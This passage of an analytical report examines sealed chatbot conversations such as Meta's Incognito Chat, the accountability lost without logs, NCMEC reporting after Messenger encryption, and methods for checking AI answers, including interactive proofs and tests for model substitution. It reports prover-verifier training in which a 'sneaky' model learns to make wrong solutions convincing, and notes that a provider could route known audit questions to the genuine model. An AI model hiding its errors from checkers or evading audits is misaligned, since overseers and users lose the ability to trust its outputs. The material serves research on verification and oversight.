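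Lawyers also rely on conversations when someone has died. Christakis and Swire list several such cases. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. The parties in Garcia v. Character Technologies settled in January 2026. In April 2026, families filed suits over deaths connected with Tumbler Ridge, a town in Canada, and Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI related to a shooting at Florida State University. In each case it matters what the person wrote, what the chatbot answered and what the company knew at the time.

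Suppose the woman from the drug example falls ill and claims that Incognito Chat told her to take 5,000 milligrams. Without a log, neither she nor Meta can prove what the chatbot wrote. This also hurts Meta if the chatbot's answer was good.

Asking the question again would not settle the dispute. A chatbot usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An investigator could put the question to the same version of the model a thousand times. If 5,000 milligrams came up in 30 of the answers, he would know her claim was plausible. If it never came up and he had used the right prompt, he would have good reason to doubt her. But he would have to rely on her memory of the prompt, and if she forgot a sentence about her weight, the results could change.

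### Research by outsiders

Independent researchers lose less than the others, mainly because providers rarely let them read users' chats in the first place. For WildChat, a collection published in 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues had to gather the data themselves. They offered free access to ChatGPT through their own website to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and collected about a million conversations.

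Researchers could use this method again whatever Meta does with its enclaves, because the participants consent and the researchers run the website. Its weakness is that people who know a stranger will read their questions probably leave out the most private ones, which are also the ones people are most likely to ask in a sealed chat.

Outsiders sometimes see real conversations because somebody leaks them. Cox's investigation of Project Lily relied in part on real prompts, and in several of the conversations the user had asked ChatGPT to keep them secret. Nobody at Meta could leak an Incognito conversation to a journalist, which protects the user but also prevents the journalist from learning how the chatbot treats people.

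Regulators and auditors face a similar problem when they examine how a company decides which conversations to report to the police. Christakis and Swire note that outside reviewers of a sealed service would have to judge the company's criteria without seeing the conversations it applied them to. Reviewers could read a rule requiring the software to act on credible threats, but not the threats it missed.

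### A provider that cannot know

When two people write to each other on WhatsApp, they are the authors and Meta only carries the messages. When someone writes to Meta AI, Meta's own product writes half of the conversation. Christakis and Swire point out that the provider of a sealed chatbot is therefore in a new position, because it originates content that it cannot inspect. They see no real equivalent in encrypted messaging.

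Their second point concerns liability. The recent lawsuits against chatbot companies rest on what the provider knew or should have known. A company that monitors its users closely collects evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, such as a record that its software flagged a conversation and nobody acted. This gives companies a reason to monitor less. With a sealed chat, Meta gives up the ability to read the conversation at all, so a court cannot later find that it knew what was in it, a consequence Christakis and Swire summarise as "no knowledge, no liability".

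The phrase overstates their argument. They expect plaintiffs to keep claiming that Meta *should* have known enough to reduce the harm, even if it knew nothing about a particular chat. Recent litigation over messaging partly supports that expectation. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate* that the state used encryption as evidence of a design choice. The state's lawyers argued that Meta understood the value of seeing abuse and then made itself less able to see it.

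The state had internal documents to support this. Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'* (2026) quotes a March 2019 message from Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy: "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." Meta disputes the state's account and says it built safety features before extending encryption. The verdict doesn't determine how a court would treat a sealed chatbot, because the jury considered many other complaints about Meta's platforms and the encryption protected messages between people. But it does suggest that a company can remain responsible for a risk it foresaw, even after it has stopped looking at individual messages.

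Because nobody can review the conversations afterwards, Christakis and Swire want to move accountability to the design stage. A regulator would have to examine the company's decisions about which requests the model refuses, what the classifiers detect, and what level of certainty is required to block an answer. For questions about medicines, a regulator might ask Meta which drugs it tested, how many wrong doses it found, and why it considered that number acceptable. Meta would have to keep records of this testing and reasoning, and a court could demand them after an injury.

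This would be a real improvement on no accountability, but it covers only the failures somebody thought to test for. Christakis and Swire themselves list requests that classifiers tend to miss, such as ambiguous questions, new tricks for evading the rules, harmful requests disguised as fiction, and manipulation spread over many turns. Companies have often learned about these from real conversations. A regulator who approves a design will not know about tricks users discover later unless someone reports them.

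Companies also have a legal reason not to look at users' content even when they can read it. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation once they become aware of it. Raghavan and colleagues therefore warn that a platform that gives up encryption may need more detection software, more trained reviewers and more staff to handle police requests.

### What happened when Meta encrypted Messenger

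The best available figures on what a company stops seeing when it encrypts messages come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. It runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse from the public and from technology companies. Meta began to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024.

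According to The Hans India's *Meta Pushed Messenger Encryption Despite Internal Child Safety Warnings, Court Documents Reveal*, an internal briefing from February 2019 estimated that if Messenger had already been encrypted the previous year, the number of cases Meta reported would have fallen by 65 percent, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million.

Reports to the CyberTipline fell 43 percent, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but more than half of that drop came from a change in counting. In March 2024 Meta started to bundle related reports, so a viral image shared by thousands of people no longer produced thousands of separate reports. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, told a US House committee that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents once NCMEC had undone the bundling. On that basis, the fall was about 7 million, or 19 percent.

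Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, identified three causes:

- Meta stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of child pornography. This accounted for 200,000 reports at most.
- Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each submitted at least 20 percent fewer reports than in 2023, for reasons that NCMEC could not explain.
- Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after NCMEC had adjusted for bundling and for the change in what Meta reported. Souras considered encryption the most probable cause.

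Facebook's decline is almost as large as the total, so the decreases at Google and the other four companies must have been small in absolute terms or offset by increases elsewhere. The timing also fits encryption as the cause. But NCMEC compared one year with the next, without a similar group of users whose messages stayed readable, and it campaigns for limits on default encryption. The 6.9 million is best read as an estimate of the combined effect of encryption and anything else that changed at Facebook that year. It may also understate encryption's full effect, since Meta didn't finish introducing it until the summer.

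The totals for 2025 are harder to interpret. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million reports, slightly more than in 2024, but over 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. A new law had also required companies to report the online enticement of children, and reports in that category rose by 158 percent. The total could therefore have risen even if Meta still saw much less of what happens on Messenger.

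A legal change in Europe offers a comparison because it stopped companies from scanning messages while encryption stayed the same. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to prohibit platforms from voluntarily scanning messages for abuse material. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. The amount of abuse is unlikely to have fallen and recovered on the same schedule. The exemption expired in April 2026.

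Fewer reports do not directly lead to fewer investigations. Zeilmann's *Weniger Kinderpornografie?* reports that cases involving child abuse images at a Bavarian prosecutors' office specialising in cybercrime rose from 8,146 in 2023 to 8,728 in 2024, the year Meta completed the encryption of Messenger, and then fell to 7,389 by mid-December 2025. The office's deputy head, Thomas Goger, suspects that encryption has reduced tips from American companies, but he said it was too early for a definite explanation and thought it would be naive to conclude that the crimes themselves had declined.

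Many reports were of limited use even when companies could read everything. In 2025 more than a tenth of the industry's reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Meta often gave investigators too little to follow up. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images companies submitted were unique. Seven million missing incidents may therefore involve many copies of known images, but also some children whom nobody else has reported.

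The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Software can recognise a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint, but it cannot recognise a wrong dose that way. Meta can run classifiers on chatbot conversations inside an enclave, but it cannot run them on its servers over encrypted messages between two people. Still, the messaging figures show how far an overseer's count can fall without any sign that the underlying problem has shrunk. A provider that sealed its chats and then received fewer complaints about wrong answers could easily mistake that drop for a fall in wrong answers.

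### The "going dark" dispute

Police forces have warned since the 1990s that encryption hides evidence from them. Raghavan and colleagues describe testimony to the US Senate in 2022 in which Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that end-to-end encryption can keep investigators from finding victims and evidence even when they have a valid warrant. He added that tips about child exploitation depend on companies being able to detect it. Raghavan is a former adviser to the FBI's director, and his article gives law enforcement's side of the dispute more space than the other.

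The strongest evidence for the warning concerns how offenders behave. Associated Press' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies’ choices make abuse harder* cites Lauren Coffren, an executive director at NCMEC, who says predators now move children to encrypted services more quickly, which makes cases harder to build. Australian regulators list Apple's encrypted iMessage among the services with the most reports of sexual extortion. Yet Apple filed only 296 reports with NCMEC in 2025, compared with nearly 11 million from Meta's platforms.

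Christakis and Swire expect the police to extend the argument to chatbots. OpenAI has referred some users' conversations to the authorities, and people have criticised it for failing to do so before the events in Tumbler Ridge. Meta cannot make such a referral about a chat it cannot read.

Swire and two co-authors, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter, reply to the general warning by calling the present a "Golden Age of Surveillance", because investigators can use location records, data about who contacts whom, facial recognition, commercial databases and the unencrypted backups that many people keep online. A sealed chat removes one source of evidence and leaves the others. The question is then whether the cases that the police could solve by reading chats justify exposing everyone else's conversations to staff, hackers and governments.

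This reply works reasonably well for a detective investigating a suspect, because phone records may place the suspect near the crime and his phone may contain the chat. It works much less well for someone who wants to check the AI. Location data cannot show whether a chatbot encouraged a frightened teenager or told him to call a doctor, and no commercial database records how often it gets doses wrong. Christakis and Swire treat the chatbot debate partly as a continuation of the old one, but they also point out that the provider's own product now writes half of the conversation, and for checking answers this difference matters more than the similarities.

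Governments and companies have not settled on one approach. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a plan to allow scanning of encrypted messages. On 8 May Meta dropped optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's private messages, saying few people used it, and five days later it announced Incognito Chat. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep that encryption off Instagram for five years but did not ban it on Facebook, which has few teenage users in the state.

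## What is the difference between trusting an output and checking it?

When nobody else can read a conversation, the user has to decide alone how far to rely on an answer. She can accept it on trust because of what she knows about its source, such as a good record or a strong incentive to be careful. Or she can check it by testing the answer itself or how the system produced it.

An output check tests the answer itself, for example by looking up the 500-milligram figure in the drug's prescribing information or running a program that the chatbot wrote. A process check tests how the answer was produced. Attestation is one example, and a proof of which model ran would be another, but neither shows that the answer is true.

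### Relying on other people's reasons

Most of what anyone believes rests on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a person has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe it. A patient can be right to accept her doctor's diagnosis even if she can't carry out the tests, judge their quality or follow the explanation.

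Hardwig considers this an odd kind of reason, because it isn't evidence for the claim. The case for a dose of 500 milligrams gets no stronger when a patient learns that her doctor has read the clinical trials. A chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A patient who asks a second doctor about the first makes the chain longer but still depends on it. Hardwig even holds that a patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not research the problem and diagnose herself.

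With a chatbot, the user usually can't see the chain. Hardwig's B trusts A because A has done the necessary research, but a language model produces a dose from patterns in text that other people wrote. The figure may come from an official leaflet, a forum post or no particular source. If the chatbot names a leaflet and the user finds the same figure there, she has checked the answer, but she now trusts the people who wrote the leaflet. Many everyday checks similarly replace a source whose record she doesn't know with one whose record she does.

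### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects to Hardwig's later description of this trust as blind. A novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own to think one expert is more reliable than another. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence, which the table applies to a chatbot.

| Goldman's source | Equivalent for a chatbot | What remains in a closed channel |
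|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Its explanations and replies to objections | All of it for the user; for others, what she shows them |
| Agreement from other experts | The same answer from another chatbot or a pharmacist | All of it, if she asks them herself |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Test scores and audits | Results from tests, but none from real conversations |
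| Interests and biases | The provider's business model and legal risks | Most of it, since much of this is public |
| Track record | The share of past answers that turned out to be right | The user's own past answers, if she kept them |

Arguments help a novice less than one might expect, because experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. A novice can still watch two experts debate and notice that one rebuts every objection while the other never does. Goldman warns, however, that quick and smooth replies may only show that an expert is a practised debater. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is very weak evidence that they are right.

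A second opinion is useful only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which describes how much evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that the second does. The weight of their agreement is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers.

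Suppose the user thinks 500 milligrams is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that a chatbot is nine times as likely to name this dose when it is right as when it is wrong. One chatbot naming it raises her confidence from 50 to 90 percent. A second, independent answer of the same quality raises it to about 99 percent, but a second answer from a copy of the first chatbot leaves it at 90. If the two chatbots learned from much of the same web text, her confidence should end up somewhere in between, and she has no good way to tell where.

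Evidence about interests is easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot provider has an interest in pleasing its users, so they have reason to be cautious when a chatbot agrees with them. Its interest in avoiding lawsuits is a reason for some trust, though a sealed chat may weaken that interest because it leaves no record for a court to examine.

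Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice today cannot judge a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can. If somebody's predictions keep coming true, even a novice can infer that this person knows the subject. For this to work, somebody has to keep the predictions until they can be checked. Meta keeps no Incognito conversations, so a track record can include only what individual users write down.

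### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody has time to check every answer. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is true, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *d* the share of false answers that a check catches. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With it, only the false answers that slip through do any harm, and the expected loss falls to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check therefore saves

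(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*,

and it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether she can deduct an expense from her taxes, and a wrong answer would cost her $2,000. If 95 percent of such answers are correct, her expected loss from trusting the answer is $100. An accountant who catches 80 percent of the wrong ones would reduce that to $20, so his check is worth up to $80 to her. If he charges $150, she is better off trusting the answer unchecked.

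The most worth spending on a check depends heavily on the stakes. For a restaurant tip that might waste $20, the limit is 80 cents. For a wrong drug dose that could lead to a $50,000 hospital stay, it is $2,000, far more than the value of the time it takes to read a leaflet. Better models lower the limit. If 99 percent of tax answers were true, the accountant's check would be worth only $16.

The check also changes how confident she should be. Suppose the accountant never rejects a true answer. Out of 100 answers, he passes all 95 true ones and misses one of the five false ones, so 95 of the 96 answers he passes are true. In general, passing such a check raises the probability from *p* to

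*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)),

which here is about 0.99. A second check, equally good at catching the remaining errors, would save her only another $17. Real checks sometimes reject true answers too, and the cost of discarding or rechecking those answers counts against the check.

To use the rule, the user needs a value for *p*, which has to come from the chatbot's record on similar questions. Without that record, she has to guess which answers are worth checking.

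### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a reviewer draws 300 answers at random, checks each one properly and finds no errors. The error rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

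If a reviewer checks *n* answers and finds no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate, *r*, solves (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 correct answers, the reviewer can conclude only that the error rate is below about 10 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, the reviewer needs about 3,000 correct answers with no errors.

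The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 80 percent of them, the limit after 300 apparently correct answers is 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. The rule also assumes that every answer of the kind she is judging had the same chance of being picked for the sample.

When a provider cannot observe conversations, it has no logs from which to draw a representative sample. Its own test questions and the chats that users choose to report are not representative. A user could save 300 of the answers she receives, but she would learn little from them about the answers that parents or kidney patients receive.

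Even a perfect sample of a model's outputs measures only its average accuracy. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a chatbot an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the chatbot scores 90 percent on algebra tests, but he can't tell from the score whether this answer is correct, so he needs a way to check the answer itself.

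### Cheap and expensive checks

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. One can assess the issue oneself or assess how reliable the experts are. The paper calls the first approach extremely unpromising because experts have training that novices lack. That judgment is too pessimistic for some questions people ask chatbots, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

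Factorisation is the standard example of a problem whose answer is harder to find than to check. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97. For suitable numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method finds the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, yet a laptop can multiply the factors together almost instantly.

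Formal proofs are also easy to check, because a program called a proof assistant can test every step. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal theorem may not match the claim the user cares about. Software tests have a similar weakness. They run in seconds but catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so a dosing program that passes every test for adults may still fail for children.

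Random tests can reduce the computation needed to check an output. Suppose a model returns C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Redoing the calculation the usual way takes about a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the user picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes about three million steps. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so the probability that it passes 20 rounds, each with a new random column, is less than one in a million.

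Other answers take a lot of time or effort to check. No one can test a forecast of next year's house prices until next year. A diagnosis depends on facts about the patient's body that the conversation may not contain, so checking it can require blood tests, a scan or weeks of waiting.

Closing the channel leaves the cheap checks intact, but for forecasts and diagnoses the user has to fall back on the model's record.

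### Answers that come with proofs

If a model supplied a proof with each answer, users could cheaply check answers that they could not have found themselves. The theory behind this goes back to interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim. A much weaker verifier asks it questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The system needs two properties:

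- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim.
- **Soundness:** no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted, except with some small probability.

In the classical theory, the prover may use unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies doubly-efficient proofs to AI safety. In these proofs, an honest prover must also be able to finish in a reasonable time.

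Amit and colleagues trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is two more numbers, 4 and −5. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model claimed that the answer was 9, no proof would work, because adding or subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

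An ordinary model with 6.3 million parameters answered 99.8 percent of questions correctly, but without proofs. After training on examples of valid proofs, the model answered 98.8 percent correctly but proved only 60.3 percent of its answers. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted a proof raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3 percent. The best method also trained the model on intermediate steps of the calculation. That model answered 98.6 percent of questions correctly and proved 96.0 percent of its answers.

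An accepted proof guarantees that the answer is right, but a missing or failed proof is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the 60.3 percent case, more than a third of the answers were correct but unproven, and a user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected them all.

Anyone who has the two original numbers, the answer and the proof can repeat the check after the conversation has disappeared, without trusting the user or the provider. But someone must first write a verifier for each type of question, and nobody has one for "is 500 milligrams safe for me?" Current methods also require a separately trained model for each type.

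### Training models to be easier to check

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the work by Amit and colleagues relies on hand-written verifiers, and it trains a verifier instead. Training could extend the method to questions for which nobody can write exact rules, but a trained verifier makes mistakes and no longer guarantees soundness.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first showed why such training might be necessary. They rewarded a model only for getting school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

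The researchers then trained two models against each other: a large "prover" that wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" that learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions.

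The contractors also became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed. If it holds, the same training that makes honest answers easier to check can also produce a model that hides mistakes well. The models' relative sizes also affected the results. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

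Making solutions readable reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the readable model's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. They propose having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, their system was right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone and 22.3 percent for their own version of the older method.

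Part of that gap may exist because Kim and Lee did not let the older method reason before it wrote its proof. They also did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

### When the verifier is a person

People make mistakes even on simple checks. Zhang and colleagues adapt the theory to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes and a model that sometimes gives an inadequate reply. In their example, a conference organiser asks whether a schedule has conflicts. For each check, she picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with the records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

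Suppose the schedule has ten requirements and breaks one of them. Each random check has a 10 percent chance of finding the conflict, so she would need 29 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. She would do better to go through all ten in order. Random checks save work only when a false claim fails in many places. Mathematicians can arrange this for formal proofs. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a way to rewrite any proof as a longer one that a verifier can check by reading relatively few randomly chosen bits. No comparable method exists for an ordinary chatbot answer.

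More checks also give a good schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, and every mistake makes a good schedule look bad, a perfect schedule has a 56 percent chance of passing all 29 checks (0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.56). Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still work better than one large check for the same total effort, if the small checks are sufficiently easier. In their matrix example, five random checks met their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices by hand did not. But they assumed how difficult each task would be for a person.

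They also ran simulations on hard science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model as the verifier. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations cannot show how well a person would do as the verifier.

### How often people check

Surveys suggest that most people rarely check AI answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. It also cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees trusted answers without checking them, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. These figures do not show how much was at stake, and it is sensible not to check an answer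 when a mistake would matter little, as with a restaurant tip.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how often people checked right and wrong answers when a system marked its uncertainty in different ways. Without any markings, people checked both at similar rates, and marking individual words or word fragments as uncertain made no significant difference. When the system gave one uncertainty rating for the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51 percent of the wrong answers and 40 percent of the right ones. When it marked uncertain relations within the answer, they clicked on links for 20 percent of the wrong answers and 12 percent of the right ones.

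Good markings can therefore direct people's attention to the right places, but many wrong answers still go unchecked. Someone who accepts answers without checking them may also get good results for a while, because most of the answers are correct. For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources as well as people's final answers.

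An AI's explanations can make its errors harder to catch. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who had read ChatGPT's explanations did worse on the questions it got wrong. In another experiment from the same year, people who answered medical questions with the help of AI checked facts significantly less often and performed worse. According to *VArify* (2026), even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, sometimes trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

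A check that people seldom use catches few errors, however good it is. Suppose users check one in five wrong answers, and a check catches the error 80 percent of the time. Users would then catch 16 percent of the wrong answers. If five in every 100 answers are wrong, they would still accept about four of those five.

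## Can anyone prove which model produced an answer?

Software could run a process check on every answer without relying on the user's patience. The most basic process check would establish which model wrote the answer. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a company can save money by advertising a large model but serving a small one. Researchers call this model substitution.

The substitute can also be an older version of the same model, or the right version after quantisation, which compresses a model's parameters and makes it cheaper to run. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for the integrity of a service. Its answers must follow nearly the same probability distribution as those of the model the customer paid for, and its bill must match the tokens it used. The first condition compares distributions because a model's choice of words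 is partly random.

Some of the clearest evidence of a problem comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, often more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested three of the services on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. One question concerned a patient in labour with major bleeding who asked to leave a hospital that could not handle a high-risk pregnancy. Google's service answered correctly in all three runs, while the resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

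If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example had bought its model access from one of these resellers, its customers probably wouldn't notice. A single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it, even for someone who can tell whether it is correct. Suppose a pharmacist thinks the assistant is equally likely to be the genuine model or the resold version, and finds that its first answer is correct. With the accuracies above, the chance that the assistant is the genuine model rises only from 50 to 69 percent.

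A substitute can also nearly match the original model on one subject and fall well behind it on another. At one reseller, the evidence suggested that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was answering in place of GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 45 percent for GPT-4o mini, but on competition mathematics it scored 3 percent, compared with 14 percent.

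### Testing a service from outside

A customer can send the same prompts to a service and to a copy of the model that she trusts, and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. The tester picks 25 prompts, such as short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers to each from the trusted copy.
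2. She collects the same number of answers from the service, with the same settings.
3. She takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they contain the same token. She averages these counts for pairs within the trusted set, for pairs within the service's set, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. She calculates the distance between the two sets:

   distance = trusted average + service average − 2 × mixed average.

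5. To set a threshold, she draws two sets from the trusted copy and calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the distance that only 5 percent of these honest comparisons exceed.

Suppose the only prompt asks for a coin flip, and the trusted model answers "heads" 80 percent of the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a substitute answers "heads" half the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.5, and so do one of its answers and one of the trusted model's. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service ran the trusted model, all three averages would be about 0.68 and the distance would be close to zero.

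Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. The test was much weaker at distinguishing parameters stored with 32 bits from the same parameters stored with 16, a change that hardly affects the answers. It detected swaps between unrelated models almost every time.

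In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one company's version of one model. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those produced by the parameters Meta had published. Each audit cost a dollar at most. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's version about as much as an entirely different model would have. Together AI's endpoints all passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, though the team says it didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

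*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a way to check which model a service is running from one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. In July 2026 he asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in four languages, which cost $34.44 in total. The pattern of a model's answers is its fingerprint, which a tester can compare with the answers of a service that claims to run the same model.

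With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner's method wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of others when the threshold was set to make the two rates equal. A smaller audit of 240 one-word answers had error rates of about 9.5 percent and cost a few cents at most.

These error rates are too high to prove that a company has cheated. If 50 out of 1,000 services substituted models, the full test would flag about 46 of them, along with 69 honest services, so six in ten accusations would be false. A flag is a reason to look more closely, and Bruckner presents his own findings that way. In the most striking one, answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are.

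A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still give bad answers. Zhang and colleagues used an older method, LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to a library of known models. Eleven of the resellers' 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. All three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right one, even though their accuracy on medical questions had fallen by more than half. The researchers could not establish why it had fallen. Testing the service directly on medical questions would have been far more useful to the pharmacy than confirming the model's name.

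Zhang and colleagues also set up their own honest and dishonest services to see how often the tests were wrong. LLMmap missed 5 percent of the substitutions, and model equality testing missed 18.7 percent. Both raised false alarms on fewer than 5 percent of honest services.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If a provider used the cheaper model for only 10 percent of requests, the distance in Gao and colleagues' test would be a hundredth as large, because it depends on the square of the difference between the two distributions. In the coin example, it would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018. A provider could also recognise a published set of test questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner expects testers to avoid this by rewording their questions, but he has not yet tested whether the fingerprints still work after rewording.

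### Repeating the computation

A verifier who has the model could run the user's prompt again and compare the outputs. But a model often gives different outputs for identical inputs, even when it always picks the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of a large Qwen model produced 80 distinct outputs.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then loses the second 0.4 the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits but adds far more numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many other users' requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the model then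 generates every later token from different text.

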